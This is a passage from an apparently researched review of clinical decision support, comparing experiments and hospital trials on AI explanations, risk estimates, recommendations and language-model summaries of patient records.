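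| What the doctor saw | Average shift in fluid dose from the unaided dose | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour | 0.872 |
| AI suggestion | 90 ml per hour | 0.002 |
| AI suggestion with feature weights | 85 ml per hour | 0.007 |

The shift counts movement in either direction, so some of it would appear by chance even if the doctors ignored what they saw, which probably explains why the 70 ml shift was not significant. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative, and it shows no sign that the weights made the advice more influential. Vasopressor doses also shifted by the same amount with and without the weights. Decisions took about 80 seconds in every condition.

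These doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and several commented that the listed factors made little physiological sense. A doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. The explanations did not noticeably change agreement in either study, although clinicians valued them in one and mostly dismissed them in the other.

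Neither study had an agreed right answer for each patient. A doctor who rejected the AI Clinician's advice may have avoided a mistake or made one, so these results cannot show whether explanations help doctors recognize bad advice.

### Wrong output, with and without reasons

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner et al., 2020) tested AI support on images of pigmented skin lesions with verified diagnoses. The 302 raters came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. They diagnosed each image, then saw some form of AI support and could change their answer. When the support gave a probability for each of seven possible diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

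The researchers then altered the AI's output so that where it had favored the right diagnosis, the probabilities now favored a random wrong one. The 155 raters in this test had a median gain of 9.5 percentage points with the genuine output and a median loss of 6.3 points with the altered output. Raters at every level of experience were vulnerable to the altered output. The researchers wrote that it was an open question whether explanations would have protected them.

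*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with a model's ratings. A standard model produced the ratings for three of those six cases, and a deliberately biased model produced them for the other three. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

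Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one of the biased models rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so in principle they made such errors visible, which is when an explanation should work best.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmap (95% interval) | Change in accuracy with heatmap (95% interval) |
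|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The changes are measured from clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have slightly reduced accuracy, had no effect, or prevented more than half of the loss. Even in the best case, clinicians would have been more accurate with no AI.

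At face value, the estimates still favor showing the heatmaps. Suppose a hospital's model gives biased output in a share *b* of cases and standard output in the rest. Without heatmaps, the net change in accuracy is 2.9(1 − *b*) − 11.3*b*, which falls to zero when *b* is about 20%. With heatmaps, it falls to zero at about 33%. The intervals are too wide for that difference to be strong evidence, and a hospital that doesn't know how often its model is biased couldn't tell whether it was below either threshold.

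Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand the explanation itself as well as what it communicates. A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced the model's output, but not what in those areas mattered. A colored patch over a rib could mean that the model responded to something in the lung behind the rib or to the bone itself. A doctor who assumes it was the lung will find the patch reassuring.

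### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest recent gain in accuracy. The AI named the features that dermatologists already use to distinguish melanomas from moles and marked where each one appeared. Seventy-six dermatologists assessed 16 images with only the AI's diagnosis to help them, and later assessed the same images with the explanation added. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of moles they identified correctly) rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (*p* = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

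An earlier version of the system had raised trust and confidence without a significant gain in accuracy. It showed every feature the AI had predicted, including doubtful ones, while the new version showed only the most certain. Shorter explanations may work better, but the new AI was also more accurate. Practice may also have helped, because everyone saw the explanations on a second look at the same images. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes practice a less likely cause of the improvement but does not rule it out.

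They also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. The dermatologists made more fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, about 5.4 more with the diagnosis alone and 6.0 more with explanations. When the AI was wrong, the two phases did not differ significantly. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging explanations by whether they lead readers to look at the original X-ray again. This tests the argument more directly than measuring trust does, although a doctor can check the image and still reach the wrong conclusion.

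Language models can generate prose explanations of their outputs. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a 2023 model.

| Output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
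|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the first is for cases where the diagnosis was wrong but the accompanying text was correct, and the second is for cases where both were wrong.

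Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone, but they followed right diagnoses somewhat more often (91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90%). In the accuracy formula, that looks like a higher *u* with an unchanged *v*.

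Part of the gain also came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in one more case out of 20, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 percentage points by which this group outperformed the group that saw one diagnosis. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. The 30.4% figure comes from only four wrong diagnoses, and the AI did not necessarily get the same cases wrong in the other formats.

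The results for the ranked list are a reason for caution about longer explanations. The list gave a short justification for each diagnosis and resembles the way doctors reason, but radiologists who saw it followed wrong advice most often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for others.

In other recent work, Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians whether feature weights, counterfactuals and rules for five high-risk patients increased their trust in the model. Participants agreed mildly that each type did, and feature weights scored highest, at 0.54 on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers recommend feature weights as the main form of explanation. But the study included no wrong predictions, so a type of explanation that also increased trust in wrong predictions would have scored just as well. *Explainable AI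 decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) claims a gain in accuracy, not just trust, but that experiment also used only correct advice.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) found a gap between clinicians' trust in recommendations and their decisions to accept them, though the study did not vary the explanations. The 68 participants, mostly nurses, each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong. On average, they trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They rejected 16% of the correct ones. An explanation that lowered trust in bad advice by a similar amount could still leave clinicians following much of it.

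Reviews of the wider literature are similarly mixed. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) cites a clinician study in which explanations raised a combined score for agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, but such a score can rise through agreement alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction and to 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of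 bias.

The newer experiments make it more plausible that a well-designed explanation adds a few points of accuracy when the AI is usually right. They don't overturn the evidence against the claim that clinicians who see the factors can tell good output from bad. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is still the most direct test of that claim, and Spitzer and colleagues' figures agree with its result.

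### The same factors without an output

Defenders of information synthesis can reply that these experiments tested a different use of the same information. Researchers designed most of these explanations to justify an output. A doctor who has just read "pneumonia likely" checks whether the heatmap fits that diagnosis, and almost any highlighted patch over the lungs will fit. Without the diagnosis, the doctor would have to ask what the highlighted findings mean. The nutrition experiment, in which people learned from explanations alone, and Miller's evaluative AI are both based on this idea.

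Tschandl and colleagues provide some support for it from medicine. Heatmaps showed that their AI gave unusual weight to the skin around a lesion when it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage. The researchers reasoned that the surrounding skin would be sun-damaged too, and that doctors miss this clue because they concentrate on the lesion. They taught medical students to look for it. The students then correctly diagnosed 47.3% of these lesions, up from 32.5%, with no AI output on the screen.

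In another part of the same study, though, raters who saw similar images with known diagnoses instead of probabilities had to draw their own conclusion, and their accuracy did not improve. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the images, compared with 4.6 seconds for raters who saw probabilities, and they opened fewer images as the test went on. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly noted in their 2023 study that information without a recommendation can direct attention but is easier to ignore. The trauma synthesis fits that description, since participants liked it but it hardly changed their accuracy.

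The students had one advantage over the raters: researchers had already worked out what the AI's attention to the background meant and stated it as a fact about skin that anyone could check. The raters had to work out the meaning themselves for each image.

Removing the output from an explanation also doesn't make it a neutral summary. If the girl's screen lists only the findings that raised her risk, it still suggests a transfusion. A synthesis would also have to include findings that count against bleeding and relevant ones that the model never used. In the 2023 sepsis study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound or a test of how the patient's circulation responds to raising the legs. A chart of the model's inputs could not have shown either result.

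## Trials in working hospitals

The clinicians' decisions in the experiments above did not affect any patients. Trials in working hospitals can show whether patients do better, and whether doctors use a display at all when they have other work to do. But most of these trials compare one display with ordinary care, so readers can judge what a recommendation adds only by comparing separate trials, which also differ in their patients and in the outcomes they measured.

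Hospital trials also provide little evidence on showing clinicians synthesized information. Displays that made no recommendation usually showed a risk estimate without the findings it was based on.

### One nausea model in two formats

The Dutch studies by Kappen and colleagues, at University Medical Center Utrecht, come closest to a direct comparison of the two designs. Both used a model that predicts a patient's risk of nausea or vomiting after surgery. The first study showed clinicians only the risk estimate, and the second added a recommendation. The predicted risk is higher for women, patients with a history of motion sickness or of nausea after surgery, operations on the abdomen or middle ear, and anesthesia with an inhaled gas. It is lower for older patients, smokers and patients who go home the same day.

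For a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, gets carsick and will stay overnight after abdominal surgery under gas anesthesia, the total is 1.23, which means odds of about 3.4 to 1, or a risk of 77%. The Utrecht system showed only the percentage. A synthesis would have listed the facts behind it, and a doctor might have noticed that the gas is the only one the anesthesiologist controls. With intravenous anesthesia instead, the model's estimate would be 71%.

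In the risk-only trial, which ran from March 2006 to December 2007, researchers randomly assigned 79 anesthesiologists either to see the estimate throughout each operation or to work as usual. They randomized doctors instead of patients because a doctor who sees the risk for some patients may get better at guessing it for others. The doctors who saw the estimates also attended lessons on the model and the available antiemetics (drugs against nausea), but nobody told them how many drugs to give at a particular risk.

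These anesthesiologists gave twice as much preventive treatment as their colleagues (rate ratio 2.0, 95% interval 1.6 to 2.4), and they directed more of it to high-risk patients. But 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting within a day, compared with 43% of the other group's patients. The odds ratio was 0.97 (0.87 to 1.1), which is consistent with a reduction of at most about three percentage points. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a reduction of ten points. The two-point difference may not have been due to the display, because the model's average predicted risk was also two points lower for these anesthesiologists' patients (37% against 39%).

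Doctors doubled their prescribing but achieved little, perhaps because the model was too weak. If one patient gets sick and another does not, the model assigns the higher risk to the first only 68% of the time. The anesthesiologists also seldom used more than two preventive measures for high-risk patients, who may need more, so the doubling was still a fairly small absolute change. The drugs may also work less well in ordinary patients than in the selected patients in drug trials. Kappen and colleagues could not separate these explanations because the trial tested the model, the doctors' decisions and the drugs together.

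*Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) covers 1,483 patients and compares those treated before and after a recommendation for preventive treatment was added to the risk assessments. The recommendation was based largely on international guidelines.

| | Risk estimate alone | Risk estimate plus recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Randomly assigned anesthesiologists | Before and after, not randomized |
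| Patients analyzed | 11,613, some of them outpatients | 1,483, all inpatients |
| Change in prevention vs. usual care | Twice as many measures | 0.5 more drugs per higher-risk patient |
| Odds ratio for nausea or vomiting | 0.97 (0.87–1.1) | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |
| Odds ratio in high-risk patients | – | 0.45 (0.28–0.72) |

Kappen and colleagues attribute the difference to cognitive effort. In interviews and a survey, anesthesiologists from the risk-only trial said they had to weigh the percentage against everything else they knew, such as whether the patient would need opioids or had a condition that a particular antiemetic could worsen. They usually did this by intuition, during operations in which nausea was not their main concern. Many thought a recommendation for each range of risk would be easier to use.

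This convincingly explains why doctors might ignore a number, but the Utrecht anesthesiologists acted on it and did too little. If cognitive effort was the obstacle, it was probably the effort of turning "77%" into a specific number of drugs, which the recommendation did for them. Kappen and colleagues accept that a probability alone may be enough where doctors already reason with probabilities.

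### How far the Utrecht comparison can be trusted

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two odds ratios. Their ratio is 0.62 (0.60 divided by 0.97), with a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.88, calculated from the published intervals. That interval doesn't account for the more serious problem, which is that the two studies differ in design. In a before-after study, any other change at the hospital between the two periods can look like an effect of the display.

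Of the 42 senior anesthesiologists in the later study, 34 had taken part in the earlier trial and had received its results. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led these doctors to prescribe more. They still think the recommendation caused the improvement, because both prescribing and nausea changed most in the patients at highest risk. That pattern is evidence against a general drift in care, but it is weaker evidence against an effect of the earlier results, because a doctor who had learned that high-risk patients were still getting sick would also prescribe more for those patients.

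The improvement is also larger than expected from the extra drugs. In drug trials, each antiemetic prevents roughly 25% to 30% of cases, so half a drug more per patient should prevent about 12% to 15%. If half of the patients would otherwise have been sick, an odds ratio of 0.60 means a fall from 50% to 37.5%. That is a quarter fewer cases, about the effect of one whole extra drug per patient. The interval is wide enough to include the smaller effect, and the recommendation may have directed the drugs to the patients likely to benefit most. Some other change in care could explain the excess equally well.

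Kappen and colleagues say their work demonstrates that the directive format has the greater effect on patients, but "suggests" would be fairer. The Utrecht studies are good evidence that a risk estimate can change what doctors do without helping patients, and moderate evidence that a recommendation did better in the same department.

The recommendation also contained a value judgment of the kind Zeiser describes. According to the 2015 report, a hospital that wants to eliminate postoperative nausea must accept giving drugs more liberally and recommend treatment at lower levels of risk.

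### A prognosis without instructions

Unlike a high risk of nausea, a high risk of death often has no obvious remedy. The REVEAL-HF trial tested what clinicians do when they are shown an estimate of that risk. *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which included 3,124 patients in the Yale New Haven Health System whose hearts could no longer pump well enough to meet the body's needs. For about half of them, chosen at random, an alert in the electronic record gave the estimated probability of death within a year. A colored bar also showed which of five levels the estimate fell into, from very low to very high, according to MDedge's *EHRs have no impact on inpatient heart failure clinical choices or outcomes* (2021).

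The alert had no detectable effect. In the alert group, 38.9% of patients died within a year or returned to the hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% under usual care (*p* = 0.89). Calculated from the patient counts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3.8 percentage points lower with the alert to 3.0 points higher. The groups also did not differ significantly in drug prescriptions at discharge, implanted defibrillators or referrals to palliative care (care aimed at comfort). Among patients at high predicted risk, MDedge reports that palliative referrals were less common in the alert group (15.6%) than in the usual-care group (23.4%).

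Ahmad concluded in an interview for Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022) that risk scores need recommendations attached, because without them "clinicians do not know what to do with this information". The trial does not establish this, because it shows only that the information changed nothing, not why. Ahmad also acknowledged to MDedge that many clinicians may have paid little attention to the alert, and adding a recommendation would not help those who do not read it.

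The number may have been hard to act on even for clinicians who read it. A 60% chance of dying within a year might be a reason to prescribe more drugs, implant a defibrillator, or stop aggressive treatment and discuss palliative care. The researchers hoped to improve all these decisions, but the display didn't show which option suited the patient. That may be why anesthesiologists in Utrecht responded to a bare percentage while heart failure clinicians did not. The anesthesiologists had also taken lessons on the model and received feedback by email on their own patients.

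Two features of the trial made an effect harder to find. Ahmad and colleagues randomized patients, not clinicians, so a doctor could see estimates for some patients and apply what they learned to the others. Also, only 23% of the patients had an ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) of 40% or less. Guidelines recommend a well-established set of drugs for these patients. For the rest, a doctor who took the alert seriously would have had fewer obvious treatments to add.

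### The same kind of recommendation in the clinic and on the ward

PROMPT-HF, another Yale trial in heart failure, instead told clinicians which drugs were missing. It randomized the 100 clinicians who treated 1,310 outpatients with a reduced ejection fraction. The alert appeared when the clinician was entering orders and listed the patient's current drugs beside those that guidelines recommend from four classes, according to the American College of Cardiology's *PROMPT-HF* (2022). I.M. Matters' *EHR alerts may help boost guideline-directed therapy for heart failure* (2022) adds that the alert also showed the ejection fraction and other relevant measurements, with a bold red "none" wherever the patient was not taking a recommended class.

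Within 30 days, 26% of patients in the alert group were taking drugs from more of the four classes than before, compared with 19% under usual care (adjusted relative risk 1.41, 1.03 to 1.93). At that rate, clinicians would need alerts about 14 patients for one additional patient to start a drug from another class. Clinicians accepted the recommendation immediately 25% of the time and said they would deal with it later 48% of the time. When they refused, the usual reasons were low blood pressure, failing kidneys, earlier side effects or the patient's wishes, all sound medical reasons to depart from a guideline.

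PROMPT-HF, which gave clinicians a recommendation, succeeded and REVEAL-HF, which gave them a risk estimate, did not, but this may not be due to the designs, because the trials measured different outcomes in different kinds of patients. PROMPT-HF's main outcome was whether prescriptions changed, so its main result doesn't show whether patients lived longer. REVEAL-HF's main outcome was deaths and readmissions. Its patients were acutely ill and in the hospital, and most had a normal or nearly normal ejection fraction. PROMPT-HF's patients were well enough to visit a clinic, and all of them had the form of heart failure that the recommended drugs treat. The drug company AstraZeneca paid for PROMPT-HF and employed three of its authors.

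PROMPT-AHF is a better comparison for REVEAL-HF. In that trial, Ahmad and others gave much the same kind of recommendation to clinicians treating 1,012 hospitalized patients. The recommendation appeared in an alert during order entry, with relevant patient data and links for ordering the missing drugs.

| Trial | Patients | Selected patient data | Risk estimate | Recommendation | Main result, alert vs. usual care |
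|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL-HF | In hospital | No | Yes | No | Death or readmission: 38.9% vs. 39.3% |
| PROMPT-HF | Outpatient | Yes | No | Yes | More drug classes: 26% vs. 19% |
| PROMPT-AHF | In hospital | Yes | No | Yes | More drug classes: 34% vs. 34% |

The recommendation made no overall difference on the ward (adjusted risk ratio 0.95, 0.81 to 1.12). A rough comparison of the two PROMPT results gives *p* ≈ 0.03, so the setting probably mattered. The hospital patients still had drugs left to add. When the alert appeared, only 20% were taking a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist, which blocks a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and 17% were taking a drug from the newest of the four classes. Prescriptions of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists did rise (1.54, 1.10 to 2.16), but not enough to change the overall result.

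Neither the risk estimate in REVEAL-HF nor the recommendation in PROMPT-AHF changed prescribing at discharge overall. This casts doubt on Ahmad's view that risk scores failed because they lacked a recommendation. In MDedge's *EHR nudges a bust for boosting guideline-directed meds in acute HF* (2023), Ahmad called the PROMPT-AHF result "not entirely surprising" and pointed to the environment that hospitals have created for care. A ward doctor may see a patient for a few days and reasonably leave long-term drugs to the cardiologist who will follow up, however well an alert is worded.

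The table also shows why none of these trials isolates the effect of the recommendation. REVEAL-HF showed a risk estimate without patient data or advice. The PROMPT alerts showed patient data and advice without a risk estimate, which is close to the information plus recommendation design, but nobody tested the same list without the advice. Removing the advice completely would be difficult, because a list of four drug classes with a red "none" beside one of them already suggests that the doctor should prescribe it.

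### An alert during the visit or a message afterward

The heart failure trials also show that the timing of advice matters a great deal. *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration* (Gautam, GC and colleagues, 2026) reviews six randomized trials. One of them, BETTER CARE-HF, randomized clinicians caring for 2,211 outpatients who were eligible to start a salt-hormone blocker. Some clinicians received an alert during the visit, others received a separate message listing their eligible patients, and the rest received neither.

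| What the clinician received | Patients who started the drug |
|---|---|
| Alert during the visit | 224 of 755 (29.7%) |
| Message listing eligible patients | 127 of 812 (15.6%) |
| Neither | 75 of 644 (11.6%) |

The alert and the message pointed to the same drug for the same kind of patient, but their results differed by 14 percentage points, twice the gain from having any recommendation in PROMPT-HF. A hospital that compares a well-timed recommendation with a badly timed summary could easily mistake the effect of timing for an effect of the recommendation.

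Gautam and colleagues conclude that passive alerts appear less effective than programs that follow patients over weeks. But their evidence on alerts comes from only two trials: PROMPT-AHF, which failed, and BETTER CARE-HF, in which the alert more than doubled the number of patients who started the drug. The review leaves out PROMPT-HF, though it seems to fit the review's criteria.

### Do recommendations predict success across trials?

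Older research looked for the features that successful systems share. Kawamoto and others reviewed 70 studies for *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (2005) and found that the systems improved clinical practice in 68% of the trials. Four features independently predicted success, as listed in Cardiovascular Business' *Clinical Decision Support*: the system gave its support automatically, gave it at the time and place of the decision, ran on a computer, and provided recommendations instead of just assessments. Of the 32 systems with all four, 94% succeeded, which implies that a little under half of the others did.

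This finding is a large part of why recommendations look like good practice, but it comes from comparing trials that differed in many other ways. Teams that write recommendations have usually picked a problem with a known right answer, such as an overdue vaccination, while teams that provide only an assessment may be working on a problem where the right answer is disputed, and would struggle to show an improvement with any display.

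Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, repeated the analysis with 162 trials. The systems improved care or health in 58% of them. The review excluded systems that only summarized patient information, so it could not test information synthesis. Two of Kawamoto's predictors, automatic advice and advice at the time of care, no longer predicted success. Systems that showed their advice inside the electronic record or ordering software were less likely to succeed than others (odds ratio 0.37, 0.17 to 0.80), perhaps because doctors learn to dismiss alerts that appear among many others. Roshanov and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians override as many as 96% of alerts.

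The strongest predictor was a requirement that clinicians give a reason for overriding the advice (odds ratio 11.23, 1.98 to 63.72). The interval is wide, so the estimate is very uncertain, and insistent advice can do harm. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert against prescribing a certain antibiotic together with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Prescribers abandoned the order 57% of the time when they saw the alert, compared with 13% when a pharmacist telephoned instead. The researchers stopped the trial because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients. In terms of the accuracy formula, the alert made clinicians give up right orders as well as wrong ones.

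Developers were also much more likely than outside evaluators to report success (odds ratio 4.35, 1.66 to 11.44). Developers may know best how to make a system work, or they may be slower to publish failures.

Comparisons within a single trial avoid much of this guesswork. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) covers 66 studies that directly compared a system with a given feature to one without it. Only one trial in the main analysis tested adding recommendations, and it found adherence to good practice 0.4 percentage points lower with them. Another trial, in a secondary analysis, found adherence one point higher with recommendations. A single trial of requiring clinicians to respond to the advice found a difference of 0.1 points, which is hard to reconcile with Roshanov's odds ratio of 11. The mPROVEN trial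 on overdose prevention, which adds a required justification to a flag, is the kind of study that could settle that disagreement.

Van de Velde and colleagues rate the certainty of their result on recommendations as moderate. There were too few trials to safely conclude that recommendations never matter, but the advice to include them had little direct evidence behind it. The later Utrecht study could not have changed the result, because the review excluded before-after studies without a control group.

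Prescriptions and adherence are also easier to change than patients' health. In the earlier reviews from which Roshanov and colleagues drew their trials, systems improved the process of care in 52% to 64% of studies, but only 15% to 31% of the studies that measured patients' health found a benefit. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* summarizes a meta-analysis of 108 studies that found small to moderate improvements in care and small changes in clinical outcomes. In the risk-only trial in Utrecht, an extreme case of this pattern, prescribing doubled but nausea did not change.

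### Record summaries in heart failure care

Of the trials Gautam and colleagues reviewed, ADMINISTER, a 2024 trial with 150 outpatients, came closest to testing information synthesis. Before a consultation, patients shared measurements from home and took an online course about their condition, and the clinic assembled a digital summary in the electronic record. Over 12 weeks, the median score for how fully patients were receiving the recommended drugs rose by 1.19 points, compared with 0.08 under usual care.

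That is a far better result than the trauma synthesis produced, but the summary was only one part of the program. The course may have made patients readier to accept new drugs, and doctors can tell from home blood pressure readings whether a higher dose is safe, which they may not be able to tell from an ordinary record. The trial was also open-label, so doctors and patients knew which group they were in. The trial supports preparing well for a consultation, and a good summary may be part of that.

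Other programs generated recommendations repeatedly. In AIM-POWER, published in 2026, software used data from patients' homes to propose dose changes every two weeks. Among 122 outpatients, a similar treatment score rose by an average of 1.72 points in 90 days, compared with 0.44 under usual care. In Medly Titrate, nurses helped adjust drugs every two weeks under fixed rules. Of the patients treated this way, 82% reached their full tolerated doses within six months, compared with 54% of the others.

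The contrast with PROMPT-AHF is large. An alert on the ward prompts a busy doctor once to change several drugs together, while these programs review the same patient repeatedly with new data and make someone responsible for each step. A doctor who hesitates over a dose because the patient's blood pressure is low can try again two weeks later. The advice may be no better than an alert's. Like PROMPT-HF, these trials mainly measured treatment, so they don't show how much longer or better the patients lived.

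Newer software can also prepare the record without patients' help. *A Pragmatic Trial Evaluating the Impact of the Anumana Clinical Decision Support* is the protocol for ACT-HF, a trial of an AI system that reviews the charts of heart failure outpatients, finds gaps in their treatment and alerts the clinician. The researchers plan to randomize up to 250 clinicians in two health systems and measure changes in drug treatment after 90 days.

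Clinicians in the control group will provide usual care. If prescriptions increase, the cause could be the automated chart review, which saves clinicians from searching the record, or the alert, which identifies what is missing from the treatment. A third group that saw the reviewed chart without the alert would separate the two effects. It would also test information synthesis in a hospital, which the Utrecht and Yale trials did not do.

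## Studies of language models that summarize and advise

The trauma displays had a fixed layout, so every doctor saw the same kinds of findings for every child. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not need one. They can summarize a patient's whole record in prose, and the information they include and its order can differ each time.

The user can also turn an information synthesis into a recommendation by asking more questions. In less than a minute, on the same screen, a doctor might ask for a summary of the girl's record, then which findings are most worrying, then whether to order blood. The answer to the second question is hard to classify as either synthesis or recommendation.

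### Two accurate summaries of one record

Suppose the girl's record has grown to several pages. Besides the findings in the original table, it now mentions her fright, the painkiller and the handlebar bruise, as well as a first ultrasound that found no blood in her abdomen. A language model might produce this summary:

> A seven-year-old girl was hit by a car. Since she was in the ambulance, her heart rate has risen from 104 to 128 and her systolic pressure has fallen from 108 to 96. Her upper left abdomen is tender, and she has become drowsy.

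It might equally produce this one:

> A seven-year-old girl was hit by a car and is awake and frightened. The first ultrasound showed no blood in her abdomen. Her systolic pressure is 96 (the lower limit for her age is 84). She has a handlebar bruise with tenderness beneath it and has been drowsy since receiving a painkiller.

Every statement in both summaries is true, so a reviewer who checked each sentence against the record would find no errors. But the first omits the ultrasound and the painkiller, and compares the patient's blood pressure of 96 with an earlier reading. The second omits her heart rate and the fall in her blood pressure, and compares the 96 with a lower limit. A doctor who reads the first will be inclined to order blood, while one who reads the second will be inclined to watch her and repeat the ultrasound.

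Katherine Goodman and two colleagues had ChatGPT-4 summarize a few real documents for a 2024 article in JAMA. According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, identical prompts about identical discharge documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasized different parts of the history. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also changed depending on whether the prompt mentioned a possible heart attack or possible pneumonia. In another case, an X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary wrongly added "fever", which completes the usual symptoms of pneumonia.

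Goodman argues that some requests for a summary, such as one for the history "relevant to the risk of heart failure", are really requests for decision support. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) quotes the team's warning that length, organization and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations". The team's examples show that summaries can vary in these ways, but they come from a handful of documents and a model from 2023, so they don't show how common this variation is now.

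Physicians' summaries are selective too. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), reviewers compared one-line summaries by physicians and by a language model without knowing which was which. One reviewer preferred a physician's summary because it mentioned chest pain along with abdominal pain, which changed the list of likely diagnoses. Another preferred the model's summary because the physician had left out a history of abnormal heart rhythms, which might have caused the patient's fall.

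### Missing facts and invented ones

Studies of accuracy usually count omissions and hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the source. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and others in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-generated notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At those rates, a 30-sentence note has about an 18% chance of containing at least one serious hallucination, if errors occur independently. The figures pool 18 experimental setups, so the best setups presumably had lower error rates.

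Reports from everyday use also suggest that omissions are the larger problem. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analyzes 147 comments from ten physicians on summaries built into their record software. The comments were mostly positive. The inaccuracies physicians reported were more often missing or confusing information than hallucinations. In one potentially dangerous hallucination, the summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate" in the record. Such comments probably undercount omissions, because readers can notice a missing fact only if they already know it or find it in the record.

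Most individual errors in model-written summaries appear to be minor. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which covered 100 hospital stays, reviewers rated the physicians' and the model's summaries about equal in quality. The model's summaries contained more errors, but reviewers rated their potential for harm as low. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reached a similar conclusion about harm with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now outdated.

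A 2026 hospital pilot tested such summaries in daily work. TechTarget reports that the tool covered 384 discharges and physicians used its text in 57% of them. They judged about 88% of 100 unedited summaries to have no potential for harm and one to be likely to cause moderate harm. With one such case in 100, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Missing details remain the main concern, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

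The physicians in that pilot edited drafts about patients they had treated. Emergency physicians who first learn about a patient from a summary are less able to check it, because they have no memory of the case.

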